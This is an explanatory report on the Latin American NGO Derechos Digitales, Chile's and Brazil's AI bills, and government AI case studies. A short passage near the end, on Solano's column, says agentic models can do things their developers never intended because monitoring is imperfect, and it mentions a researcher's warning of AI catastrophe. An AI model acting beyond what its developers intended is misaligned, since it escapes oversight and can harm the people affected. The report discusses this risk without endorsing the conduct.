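# Derechos Digitales on AI legislation in Chile, Brazil and Latin America

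## The organisation and the two bills

Derechos Digitales (Spanish for "digital rights") is an independent non-profit organisation, based in Santiago, that works on human rights and digital technology across Latin America. It began in Chile in 2005. In an account of its first 20 years, it lists copyright, privacy, surveillance, freedom of expression and data protection among the debates of that period, with artificial intelligence as the newest.

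Two of the countries where Derechos Digitales works, Chile and Brazil, are trying to pass general AI laws. Chile's bill combines a motion that legislators filed in 2023 with a bill that President Gabriel Boric's government sent to Congress on 7 May 2024. Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, grew out of a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. Each bill has passed one house of its country's congress, but as far as the public record shows, neither had become law by early December 2026.

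### People and money

Juan Carlos Lara, a Chilean lawyer, and Jamila Venturini, a Brazilian journalist and researcher, share the post of executive director. The board above them has three members, all Chilean, and Flavio Tapia is its president. Derechos Digitales' *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America* describes the staff as coming from more than ten countries, though the 17 people on that page come from nine. Five are from Chile, three from Colombia and two from Brazil.

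AI law falls mostly to the public policy team. Its director is Paloma Lara-Castro, a lawyer from Paraguay, and its two coordinators are also lawyers, Lucía Camacho from Colombia and Marina Meira from Brazil. *Memoria anual 2025* (Wahnish, 2026), the organisation's latest annual report, gives some idea of which staff speak on which topics. During 2025 Lara-Castro talked to the newspaper El País about community AI projects, and Camacho explained to the magazine Rest of World why courts struggle with crimes that involve AI. Lara discussed police use of AI on the podcast El Hilo, covering Chile's predictive policing and facial recognition cameras.

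Derechos Digitales has a small budget, with income of 1,026,775,532 Chilean pesos in 2025 (about US$1 million at the December 2026 exchange rate), about 13% less than the 1,186,556,026 pesos of 2024. The organisation's *How We Are Funded* says that the money comes from philanthropic foundations, international cooperation agencies and civil society organisations, and that outside auditors check its spending.

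The names are in Derechos Digitales' *Annual Report 2024*, which credits seven donors:

- the Ford Foundation
- the Mott Foundation
- the Tides Foundation
- the New Venture Fund
- Internews Network, which supports independent media
- Omidyar Network Services, part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder
- the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body

All seven funders are North American, and none supplied more than 22.57% of the year's income. The organisation therefore depends on foreign philanthropy, but not on any single funder.

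Two of these donors publish their grants, and neither grant is specifically for work on an AI bill. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for Derechos Digitales' exploration of interventions* records US$275,000 for work on labour and digital rights from October 2023 to June 2026. The Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* records US$200,000 for 2026 and 2027. Mott says it is concerned about surveillance technology, including facial recognition, being used against journalists, human rights defenders and marginalised communities. Some of this overlaps with what an AI law would regulate.

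### How it works

Derechos Digitales lists seven areas of work in *What we do*, including AI, internet governance and the digital economy. In each area it does research, policy analysis, public outreach and training, and gives small grants to other groups.

The AI research leans towards what governments do with the technology. Derechos Digitales' *Memoria anual 2024*, the Spanish edition of that year's report, links to case studies of state systems in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Paraguay. A study from 2025 compares regulatory sandboxes in Latin America and Europe. (A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets developers test a product under special rules.)

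The organisation takes such material to the people writing the rules. On 10 July 2024 it addressed the science and future committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies, two months after Boric's bill arrived there. In 2025 it sent a paper on AI in Latin American courts to the United Nations expert on the independence of judges. According to Wahnish, the paper contributed to a UN report that July. The organisation also trains officials, and in March 2025 it helped teach a course for public-sector data managers at the Organization of American States.

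Derechos Digitales also awards grants. In 2025, two funds it manages received 195 applications and supported 25 of them, with a little over US$130,000 in total. The organisation belongs to more than 20 networks, including Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American digital-rights groups, and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include civil society groups and technology companies. According to the Global Network Initiative's member profile, *Derechos Digitales*, the organisation also coordinates national activists so that they have influence in regional debates.

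With a staff of 17 and seven areas of work, Derechos Digitales can't follow every clause of two bills in two countries. Much of its work also goes through joint texts, which makes its own influence hard to separate from its partners'.

### Four regulatory ideas

Most of the argument over both bills depends on four terms. One hypothetical example illustrates all four: a labour ministry buys software that scores unemployed people and decides who gets a benefit.

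Under **risk-based regulation**, the rules are stricter for systems that could do more harm. Legislators sort uses into classes in advance and ban those in the highest class. The ministry's software controls people's income, so it would probably fall into a high-risk class, and both the supplier and the ministry would have duties to meet before switching it on. A chatbot that gives the ministry's opening hours would involve almost no duties. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of this type.

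**Rights-based regulation** is based on the rights of the people a decision affects. Someone turned down by a ministry that used software to score her is entitled to know that it did so, to hear the reasons and to have a human review the case. She keeps these rights even if the ministry has persuaded a regulator that its software is low-risk.

A legislature can use both risk classes and rights, as PL 2338/2023 does, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Risk classes impose duties before anyone is harmed, but they protect people only if the system has been classified correctly. Rights still apply when the classification is wrong, though they tend to help only after the harm is done, and only people who find out and complain.

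An **impact assessment** is a study of how a system may affect people's rights, carried out before and during its use. Before signing the contract, the ministry would check whether the software marks down, for example, women who left work to raise children or people from rural districts with incomplete records. It would repeat the check while the system is in use, because both the software and the applicants change.

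**Algorithmic transparency** is an institution's duty to publish which automated systems it uses, for what purpose, with what data and from which supplier. Here the ministry would publish an entry for the scoring software on its website. This differs from explaining a decision to the person it affects. A public register is for journalists, researchers, rival suppliers and applicants who never suspected that a machine was involved.

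### Chile's AI bill

Congress formed Chile's AI bill by merging two bills. The older one, number 15.869-19, is a motion, meaning that members of Congress proposed it. The newer one, number 16.821-19, came from the executive on 7 May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies passed the merged bill, which then moved to the Senate for its second stage. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, which covers the Senate committee's vote of early November 2026, does not give the date of the merger or of the Chamber's vote.

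The text before that committee follows the EU AI Act and is risk-based in the sense above. It covers those who supply, deploy, import or distribute AI systems, whether they are Chilean or foreigners domiciled in Chile. There are four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill bans these systems. Examples are social scoring, manipulation of behaviour that causes harm, and real-time remote biometric recognition in public spaces, the last with narrow exceptions.
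- **High risk.** These systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties, and a supervisory authority would audit them.
- **Limited risk.** The duties are lighter.
- **No evident risk.** This class takes in whatever is left.

The bill would place strict limits and heavier obligations on systems used in education, employment, health and public order. It would also create an authority to supervise compliance and impose fines.

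Those fines run up to 20,000 UTM. The UTM is a unit of account that Chile uses for taxes and penalties and adjusts for inflation every month. In early December 2026 a UTM was worth 72,802 pesos and a dollar 1,027.82 pesos, so the maximum fine was about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.4 million. That is a modest sum for a large technology company, though it is more than Derechos Digitales' yearly income.

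The Senate stage has been slow, mainly because the government changed. On 30 August 2026, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that President José Antonio Kast's government would file a substitute amendment, which replaces the entire text of a bill, "in the coming days". A week later the science ministry was still preparing it, according to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026). By 4 November the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and budgetary objections to the draft, according to the radio station Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

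The Senate's committee on the future, science and technology had been waiting for that amendment. When it did not arrive, the committee's five senators unanimously approved the existing bill in principle. A vote in principle (in Chile, on the "idea de legislar") settles only that there should be a law on the subject, so a senator who dislikes most of the articles can still vote yes. The vote made the bill ready for the Senate floor, and the committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

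Olmos and Rivera (2026) reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that the government submitted the substitute amendment to Congress on Friday 4 December. That was the day of the deadline, more than three months after the announcement. The amendment would replace the bill's preventive model with one that requires no prior authorisation and leaves penalties to other laws.

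Two texts were under consideration in early December 2026, and only the older one contains the four classes and the 20,000 UTM ceiling. No report of a vote by the full Senate had appeared by 7 December. If the Senate approves the bill in principle, senators must still consider the articles and amendments, and any change they make sends the bill back to the Chamber of Deputies. If the Chamber rejected the changes, a committee of members from both houses would look for a compromise.

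### PL 2338/2023 in Brazil

Brazil instead gave the first draft to a commission of jurists. In 2022 the Senate appointed 18 experts, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to write a single text to replace three earlier AI bills. The commission took evidence from Derechos Digitales and others, and delivered its draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

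A temporary Senate committee spent more than a year rewriting the draft. It approved its version on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December.

The Senate's text combines risk-based and rights-based regulation. It bans uses that pose "excessive risk" and puts extra duties on high-risk ones, including an algorithmic impact assessment. It also has a chapter on the rights of affected people. Everyone is entitled to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to privacy and protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system may also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. Because these stronger rights depend on the system's risk class, the bill is less purely rights-based than its chapter headings suggest.

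A network of existing regulators would enforce the bill, and the national data protection authority would coordinate them. Fines could reach 50 million reais for each violation or, for companies, 2% of turnover.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which created a special committee for it in 2025. The Chamber uses such committees when a bill would otherwise have to pass through several permanent ones. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from the state of Paraíba, became the rapporteur, who writes the version that colleagues vote on.

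In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that had looked close. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, Lins (2026) reported on 9 June in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An agreement would help because PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate. If the Chamber amends it, the Senate has the final say on the amendments before the bill goes to the president, and could reject them within weeks.

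On 25 August 2026, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), an article about Ribeiro's priorities during the election campaign, still described him as the bill's rapporteur. This is the latest dated reference to the bill. No report of a committee or floor vote in the Chamber has been found, and the bill's exact status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

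The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, most unfinished bills are then archived, but those that came from the Senate are not. Special committees do lapse. Without a vote before then, PL 2338/2023 would remain pending, and the new Chamber would have to decide who takes it up.

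## Its human-rights and Global South case for AI rules

Derechos Digitales made its fullest regional argument on 2 March 2026, in a 49-page answer to a questionnaire from the Organization of American States' Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression. In *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, Mantilla and Camacho (2026) argue that Latin American governments already use AI on people who can't see how it works or challenge the result, and that no country in the region has adequate legislation on this. They also argue that copying Europe's rules won't be enough, because US technology companies resist local law, and that the people most affected have had little part in writing any of the rules.

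### Ten government systems

Derechos Digitales draws its evidence about governments mainly from ten case studies, each covering one system, which it published between 2021 and 2024 under a research programme that began in 2019. For most of them, the researchers could get information only through freedom-of-information requests.

In Chile, Alerta Niñez ("child alert") gives each child a risk index, meant to predict whether someone will violate that child's rights. Local children's offices use it to decide which cases to take first. The model was trained on child-protection records, school enrolment and grades, the state's register of households and neighbourhood crime statistics, among other data. Valderrama's 2021 study found that the tender for the system had no basic criteria for transparency, fairness or accountability. The only known consultation was a set of interviews with five experts,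 and officials withheld information, saying the system was a pilot. Mantilla and Camacho don't report any child whom the index misjudged, but they object that outsiders had no way to find such a case.

Chile's police, the Carabineros, use another system to predict where crimes will happen, and send patrols there. When Buschman studied it in 2021, 58 police stations had it. The country's comptroller general had reported faults in how the police stored and secured the data, and Buschman found that the data exaggerated crime in some urban areas. Such an error can grow, because officers sent to a neighbourhood record more offences there, and those records then lead to more patrols. The only audits were internal and checked technical performance against preset levels of prediction.

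Brazil's Auxilio de Emergencia was a cash benefit that reached 67.8 million people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dataprev, a state technology company, matched applicants against several government databases, and software decided who qualified without human supervision. Tavares and colleagues found in 2022 that people rejected by the software had no administrative appeal and had to go to court. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means, even though some Indigenous and quilombola communities (the latter founded by people who had escaped slavery) had poor mobile coverage.

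The Mexican state of Guanajuato uses SATPE to rank pupils by their risk of dropping out, so that schools can step in. Ricaurte and Nájera concluded in 2024 that it had made staff more aware of dropout but had not reduced it. The privacy notice for families had no specific provisions on SATPE and no explicit safeguards against other uses of the data. The summary in the submission has no dropout figures and no comparison with other schools, so the finding that SATPE had not reduced dropout is hard to judge.

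Prosecutors in Colombia have used IBM's Fiscal Watson software since 2017 to link criminal complaints with similar features. For their 2024 study, Palacios, Forero and Labarthe asked the prosecutor's office how it worked, but the office refused to give details, citing IBM's trade secrets and intellectual property. It isn't known exactly which sources the software searches, and the office publishes nothing on how well it performs. Mantilla and Camacho warn that this could produce mistaken or biased decisions, though they give no example.

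Saavedra and Upegui's 2021 assessment of PretorIA, another Colombian system, was much more favourable. The Constitutional Court uses PretorIA to sort *tutelas*, the lawsuits by which Colombians defend their fundamental rights, before choosing a few for review. Saavedra and Upegui found it unlikely to harm privacy, because it doesn't centre on personal data and makes no predictions when the court selects cases. It also can't make judicial decisions. They criticised the court for explaining too little about how PretorIA works.

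The other four studies are shorter on consequences for individuals:

| System | Year of study | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| SINE, job matching, Brazil | 2021 | Workers can't challenge the profiles or matches that the system gives them |
| CoronavirusUY, Covid app, Uruguay | 2021 | The government launched it without formal evaluation or public participation |
| EmpleaPY, job portal, Paraguay | 2024 | It had no privacy policy, though staff still made the final matches by hand |
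| Boti, city chatbot, Buenos Aires | 2024 | The purposes for collecting data were vague, and users had no way to refuse |

### What the cases can show

One case study is enough to establish that a system lacked a safeguard, such as an appeal against a refused benefit, but ten can't establish how common such gaps are. Nothing suggests that these ten systems are a representative sample. The case studies also don't measure how often the software is wrong, or whether officials working by hand would do better.

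Some of the evidence is also old. Five of the ten studies date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and two concern pandemic programmes. Mantilla and Camacho describe Alerta Niñez as a pilot "at the time of the research" but don't say what has happened to it since.

The studies give stronger evidence of secrecy than of people being unable to contest decisions, which only the two Brazilian studies clearly show. Courts elsewhere have sometimes helped. In 2022 an Argentine court suspended Buenos Aires's facial recognition system for finding fugitives after civil society groups sued. Derechos Digitales took part as *amicus curiae*, an outside party that gives the court its opinion. But an audit that the court required still hasn't happened, partly because the supplier claims trade secrecy. In Colombia, winning access to the source code of CoronApp, a government Covid app, took about five years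 of litigation. Legal challenges can work, but they are slow and suit organisations with lawyers better than someone who has just lost a benefit.

Mantilla and Camacho cite other people's counts to show the scale of government AI. The University of the Andes in Colombia has recorded 157 government chatbots in Latin America. Al Sur, the consortium to which Derechos Digitales belongs, counted 45 new facial recognition projects from 2021 to 2025, against 38 in an earlier study covering 2017 to 2019. The later count covers five years and the earlier one three, so the yearly average fell from about 13 to nine, although the submission presents the figures as a clear upward trend.

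### Transparency rules in Chile and Colombia

Mantilla and Camacho say that no country in the region has clear and sufficient legislation, in line with inter-American standards on access to information, on how the state develops, buys and uses AI. Peru does have a general AI law, the only one in the region by their count in March 2026, so their claim is about the quality of legislation. They don't explain where Peru's law falls short, which makes the claim less secure than it sounds.

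They did find two sets of rules on algorithmic transparency, neither of them legislation. Chile's is Resolution 371 of 12 August 2024, from the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information. It recommends that agencies publish what type of system they use, who supplied it, what data it processes, where to complain and any impact assessments they have done. It also recommends that they stop citing a system's complexity to refuse information requests.

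Colombia's Joint Directive 007, of 30 September 2025, is stronger than Chile's recommendations, which are purely voluntary. The inspector general and the ombudsman issued it after the Constitutional Court ordered them to in its CoronApp ruling. Agencies must publish similar details, update them every year, and write disclosure duties into contracts with suppliers, the point on which requests about Fiscal Watson failed. They must also analyse a system's impact before using it for critical tasks, such as allocating benefits, predicting crime or school dropout, or providing services to children. The directive doesn't directly create individual rights, but according to its text it is binding within the public administration.

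Derechos Digitales thinks Chile's resolution and Colombia's directive are both too weak. The resolution doesn't explain how to carry out an impact assessment or what the assessment must contain. The directive offers people the support of the two institutions if a system violates their rights, but no new legal remedy.

Mantilla and Camacho also report that authorities in neither country comply. They don't list the agencies they checked, and those in Colombia had only five months to prepare. They also say that Chile's council hasn't monitored uptake and that the effect there is therefore uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified finding of non-compliance.

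### European-style law and US companies

Mantilla and Camacho say that since 2023 legislators across the region have proposed bills that copy the European model of AI regulation. To predict how such laws would fare, they look at data protection, where Brazil and Colombia already have laws modelled on Europe's. The comparison is fair because much AI runs on personal data. A data protection law can cover AI without mentioning it, as Juan Manuel García argued in September 2026 in Derechos Digitales' *Protección de datos*.

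Mantilla and Camacho's main example is a privacy policy from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that took effect on 26 June 2024 and allowed the company to use people's data for its AI. Meta gave Europeans a way to refuse, but not Latin Americans. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority suspended the use of personal data to train Meta's AI in the country. It lifted the suspension, with restrictions, on 30 August, after Meta promised Brazilian users a way to object. Mantilla and Camacho say Colombians got no opt-out, but they cite no source for this.

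The submission concludes that companies respond more to the size of a market than to the content of its law. That may be right, as Brazil has about four times as many people as Colombia. But Brazil's regulator also issued an order, and the submission gives no indication that Colombia's did. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of market size from that of the order. Brazil's experience also partly contradicts the premise, because a regulator enforcing a European-style law got a US company to change its practice within two months.

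X, Elon Musk's social network, is a better example of resistance. A Brazilian court suspended it in 2024 after it repeatedly disobeyed court orders. In January 2026 three Brazilian authorities recommended that X stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised deepfakes of women and children. X's Brazilian company replied that it had no legal connection with the social network. Mantilla and Camacho expect similar disputes over jurisdiction under future AI laws. They add that data protection authorities in the region lack the staff and technical skill to keep up with large companies, a problem that new AI duties would worsen unless budgets also grew.

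### Bans, assessments and risk classes

The Global South argument is also about who designs the systems and who is consulted. The main suppliers of facial recognition to the region's governments are foreign companies, including France's IDEMIA and Japan's NEC. An EU-funded programme, EUROFRONT, helps six South American countries acquire biometric technology for their borders, so Europe exports surveillance tools to the region as well as its model for regulating them. Language models work poorly in Guaraní and other mainly oral languages because there is little data to train them on.

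Governments in the region have done little to correct the imbalance. In a 2022 study of how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay prepared their national AI strategies, Derechos Digitales found that companies took part more than universities and civil society combined. None of the four governments could trace how public comments had changed its strategy.

Derechos Digitales wants governments to ban or suspend AI tools that are incompatible with human rights, and to stop using facial recognition in public spaces until the authorities can show that it respects privacy. It also wants them to publish regular human-rights impact assessments of the systems they design, buy or operate. It says courts should adopt no more AI until there are rules for it. It asks companies to disclose the value, purpose and length of their government contracts, and to refuse to sign any with states that lack adequate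 rules on matters such as privacy. Taken literally, this last demand would rule out contracts with Honduras, Guatemala, Bolivia and Venezuela, which had no data protection law in March 2026.

The submission takes no position on whether a law should sort AI systems into risk classes. Mantilla and Camacho describe the three risk levels that Brazil's judicial council adopted for courts in 2025 and object only that these may not match the country's future AI law. They demand assessments of all AI in public services, whatever its risk class, which is closer to rights-based regulation.

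In *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, a guide for Latin American legislators from the international digital-rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena advises against risk classes and against importing the EU AI Act. He argues that risk classes turn fundamental rights into something to trade against innovation, and that exceptions for national security or migration control become a way to avoid the law. He would instead require a human-rights impact assessment before any AI system is deployed. The guide isn't entirely consistent, because it also proposes a public register that would list "high-risk" systems, and someone would have to decide which systems qualify. These positions can't be attributed to Derechos Digitales, which didn't sign the guide.

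Joint texts are better evidence of who its partners are. In 2025 it wrote to UN bodies about:

- elections, with Karisma (Colombia), TEDIC (Paraguay) and IPANDETEC (Panama)
- AI in counter-terrorism, with CELS and Fundación Vía Libre, both Argentine
- AI and cultural rights, with the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network

The Mexican group R3D answered the rapporteur's questionnaire separately.

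### Neither destroyer nor saviour

On 2 October 2026 Derechos Digitales published *Ni destructora ni salvadora*, a column by Nicole Solano Chavarría on predictions that AI will either save humanity or end it. Solano argues that both predictions wrongly treat the technology as having a will of its own and its future as inevitable. She says that AI is the result of human decisions, and that the story of an all-powerful machine helps large companies attract investment, avoid responsibility and influence regulation. She would replace "fictional panic" about the future with democratic control of the harm AI already does.

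She is right that people decide what to build and where to use it, and the Grok deepfakes are a good example of present harm. But her claim that AI isn't autonomous needs qualifying. By late 2026, leading models work as agents that choose their own steps through software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for aligning and monitoring these agents remain imperfect, so they can do things their developers never intended, even without a will of their own.

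One of the articles Solano links to is about a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, an AI company, saying that AI could kill us before 2030. He may be wrong, but people don't usually resign to attract investors, so it is also a mistake to treat the fear as mainly a corporate story.

Alarm about AI does not necessarily lead to weaker rules. El Mostrador's opinion column *La IA nos quiere aniquilar* (2026), published a few days earlier, called for public bodies that could demand information, inspect the technology and halt development when people's safety is at stake. Another El Mostrador column, *El falso dilema de la IA* (2026), argued that people can marvel at AI's benefits and still demand effective rules against its most dangerous consequences. Derechos Digitales' own proposals for disclosure, prior assessment and suspension would help against both present and future harms, so it has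 little to gain from making people choose which to address.

### The innovation objection

Opponents of control-first regulation say it would hold back innovation and development. Kast's government in Chile has acted on a similar view, with an amendment that requires no prior authorisation. In Brazil, according to Mantilla and Camacho, some legislators want softer rules to avoid scaring off investment.

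The argument against AI rules is stronger than Derechos Digitales tends to allow. Much of the cost of an impact assessment is the same for small and large companies, so Google can absorb it more easily than a start-up in Santiago or a town hall in rural Paraguay. Delay also harms people, especially where doctors, teachers and judges are scarce. The government launched the Auxilio de Emergencia app on 7 April 2020, more than 22 million people registered within 24 hours, and payments began on 9 April. A full assessment beforehand would have kept poor families waiting for money during a pandemic. Derechos Digitales itself accepts that laws on data protection, consumer rights and competition already apply to AI, so an opponent can reasonably ask why the region doesn't enforce those first.

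Mantilla and Camacho address speed in their discussion of Uruguay's Covid app, where they write that a rapid response counts as a success only if solid human-rights protections were already in place. On investment, they mostly blame lobbying. They cite Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, which counted at least 83 visits by technology-company lobbyists to the congressional committee on Brazil's AI bill. Several members took more flexible positions afterwards. This doesn't prove that the visits changed their minds, and lobbyists can make sound arguments. The submission doesn't estimate what its proposals would cost a small firm or a ministry.

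The case studies contain a better reply than the organisation's own. The worst fault in Auxilio de Emergencia was the lack of an administrative appeal, and the government could have opened one a few weeks after the first payments without delaying any of them. Derechos Digitales also supports some uses of AI. It praises AymurAI, which anonymises court rulings to improve data on gender violence, and AIkuaa, which transcribes spoken Guaraní. But both are small public-interest projects, so they show little about how prior assessments would affect a hospital system or a company trying to grow.

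## Its positions on Chile's AI policy and bill

Derechos Digitales criticised Chile's draft AI policy in detail in 2021 but has published very little on the AI bill. It spoke at a hearing on the bill in July 2024, but no text of its remarks has been found, nor any column, joint letter or press quotation in which it takes a position on a particular article of the bill. Some of its documents on other subjects suggest what it would object to in the bill.

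### The 2021 comments on the draft policy

Derechos Digitales' comments on the draft policy, *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, are undated. They refer to 2020 as past and to the second public consultation as just over. The government approved the final policy on 20 September 2021, so the comments must date from earlier that year.

Derechos Digitales mainly argued that human rights should come before ethical principles. It pointed out that no set of ethical principles is universally agreed, whereas Chile already has binding duties under international human rights law. It wanted the law to set limits on any AI project, and it wanted companies that develop or sell AI to be responsible for protecting human rights, as well as the officials who make policy. Putting human rights first matters in practice because a company can pick the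 ethical principles that suit it, and someone it harms usually can't sue it for breaking one.

The organisation also thought the draft lacked a proper diagnosis of how far Chile had got with AI. The draft mentioned international indicators, such as an Oxford index of government readiness for AI, but gave no systematic account of what people in Chile were already building and using. Without one, the draft's enthusiasm for new projects looked to Derechos Digitales like "techno-optimism" rather than a response to a known need.

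The draft's example was Alerta Niñez, the child risk index, which it presented as a success. Derechos Digitales replied that nobody could support that claim because there was no public evaluation of the programme. It also doubted that Alerta Niñez was AI at all, though its later work includes the same system as a case study of government AI.

Some of the criticism was about drafting. One "priority action" was a promise that a government department would lead "multiple initiatives". Derechos Digitales wanted each action to have a responsible body and a deadline, as in Chile's open-government plans.

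Finally, Derechos Digitales criticised the consultation's online form, which limited comments to 1,500 characters, about 250 words, and asked people to rate the draft's principles and objectives on a scale. It argued that people tend to choose the middle of such scales, and that someone can support a principle but reject its wording. Neither round of consultation let people question the policy's structure. Derechos Digitales filled in the form on time, then sent its six pages of comments separately.

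### What the government did next

The government updated the policy in 2024, together with an action plan. There is no evidence that the 2021 comments changed either version, but some of the things requested in them did happen.

The government came closest to meeting the demand for binding rules. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, two legal scholars and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica, describes the bill as part of the 2024 policy's goal of building a comprehensive legal framework for AI. But Chile had other reasons to legislate. The EU was finishing its AI Act, and a Senate working group of more than 100 specialists contributed to both the policy and the bill, according to slides by Etcheverry (2024), then the science minister.

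The diagnosis is only partly complete. Chile was the first country to apply UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a state is to use AI ethically, but that assessment is not a list of the systems in use. In December 2025, Amunátegui and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms the state uses were still unknown. Derechos Digitales was still relying on its own 2021 case study of Alerta Niñez when it wrote to the Organization of American States in March 2026.

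The action plan addresses the complaint about vague actions, at least in form, but Derechos Digitales still finds the policy too general on social networks. In *Regulación de plataformas en Chile*, a brief on digital platforms, Camacho (2026) looks at how the government followed up an advisory commission's recommendations on disinformation. In reply to a freedom-of-information request in 2024, the government cited the updated policy's chapter on governance and ethics. Camacho objects that this chapter covers algorithmic transparency in general and gives little detail on how social networks work.

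### The AI bill

The Chamber's science and future committee heard more than 35 participants in 2023 and 2024, including Derechos Digitales. Amunátegui and colleagues review the criticisms raised at those hearings and attribute them to Amazon, the Council for Transparency and an internet industry association, among others, but attribute none to Derechos Digitales.

*Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos*, María Paz Canales's slides of October 2023, gives her affiliation as Global Partners Digital, where she was legal director. Her objections to the 2023 motion included its short list of high-risk systems and the weak duty to inform people in article 10. These can't count as positions of Derechos Digitales, even though Canales had earlier written about AI for the organisation, the slides link to its AI website, and Global Partners Digital later paid for Camacho's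 brief.

On five disputed parts of the bill, the nearest statements by Derechos Digitales come from texts about Latin America or other countries:

| Issue | Nearest documented position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public spaces | Governments should stop using it until they can show that it respects privacy | March 2026 |
| Exceptions for security forces | Governments should ban predictive AI in counter-terrorism | August 2025, joint text |
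| Companies classifying their own systems | None found | |
| Supervisory authority | Data protection authorities in the region lack staff and technical skill | March 2026 |
| Remedies | Colombia's directive on government AI is too weak, partly because it creates no new legal remedy | March 2026 |

Derechos Digitales and the bill conflict most clearly on facial recognition. Boric's original text banned real-time biometric identification in public but exempted public-security uses, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). The Supreme Court's report on the bill, *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (Poder Judicial, 2024), lists the ban and its exceptions under article 6. In the version that reached the Senate, the banned uses are in article 7, and CNN Chile describes the exceptions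 as very limited. Still, the police are the most likely users of live facial recognition in the street, so an exception for them could defeat much of the ban's purpose.

In August 2025, CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) told a UN rapporteur that copying European AI rules would open the way to remote biometric identification in Latin America, including for counter-terrorism. Chile's bill follows the European model, so this is the closest thing to a published objection to the bill from Derechos Digitales. But the warning is about the region, and Derechos Digitales made it jointly with two Argentine groups. *Inteligencia artificial biométrica en Chile* (2025), a University of Chile thesis, addresses Chile directly and concludes that the AI bill and the country's data protection rules give people too little protection against biometric AI.

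### The deepfake bill

In July 2026 the Chamber of Deputies approved in principle a separate bill on deepfakes, with 128 votes in favour. The bill recognises a "right to digital integrity", according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). It covers content made or altered with AI to imitate a person's image, body or voice. Zecchetto (2026), in *Proyecto de ley para proteger la identidad digital de las personas*, reports that it sets penalties for offenders and specific duties for platforms.

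No statement by Derechos Digitales on this bill has been found either. Camacho's brief, published a few months before the vote, suggests it might have mixed views. She lists Chile's slow response to the sharing of intimate images without consent as one of the gaps in its law, and a deepfake law could help fill it. But she also repeats criticism of a 2021 bill that would have made platforms liable for users' posts even when the platforms were not at fault. If the deepfake bill's duties were similarly broad, platforms would have a reason to delete satire along with abuse.

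### The government's case for a lighter law

Ximena Lincolao, President Kast's science minister, thinks Boric's bill relies too much on European-style prevention and bans. T13 reported in August 2026 that she called it "incongruent". She prefers the approach of the United States and Singapore, which aims to encourage investment and innovation. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she argues that a country that only observes is a passenger. She wants a flexible law without risk categories, so that people can develop, test and experiment with AI at every level. She rejects the idea that Chile has to choose between innovation and safety.

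Besides objecting to red tape, Lincolao shares Derechos Digitales' concern about dependence on AI designed elsewhere, but she wants Chile to address it by building more of the technology itself. A law that only foreign companies could afford to follow would make that dependence worse.

In 2025, under President Boric, the science ministry maintained that the existing bill did not require prior authorisation, as Amunátegui and colleagues report, so the promise of a law without it is a smaller change than it sounds. Under the existing bill, companies would have to meet the requirements for high-risk uses, and the authorities would check compliance afterwards. The bigger changes are dropping the risk classes and leaving penalties to general and sector-specific laws. Protection would then depend on whether those laws cover the harm in question. According to Corvalán, experts had warned in September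 that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

Lincolao's draft also offered technology companies 100% accelerated depreciation, which generally lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment from its taxable profit at once instead of over several years. Cooperativa reported in November that people in the government had objected to this because of the cost to public finances. Olmos and Rivera report that the amendment the government filed on 4 December leaves tax incentives for later debate, so the objections seem to have had some effect.

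It also leaves the use of copyrighted works unresolved. Derechos Digitales has raised a concern on this subject, with Camacho writing that Chilean law fails to protect artists whose work companies use to train generative AI. Article 3 of the older bill at least counts a breach of copyright as an "incident".

According to Olmos and Rivera, the amendment focuses strongly on the state. That could suit Derechos Digitales, whose evidence is mostly about government systems, if the amendment imposes duties on ministries and doesn't just encourage them to use more AI.

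### The Universidad Católica critique

Amunátegui and colleagues accept that AI can harm fundamental rights but think the bill is a poor way to prevent it. They compare a framework law for AI to one for electricity or mathematics, because the danger depends on how the technology is used. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that helps with surgery raises questions of medical liability. They argue that regulators in each sector already know these problems, and that adding a general law would create overlaps and contradictions.

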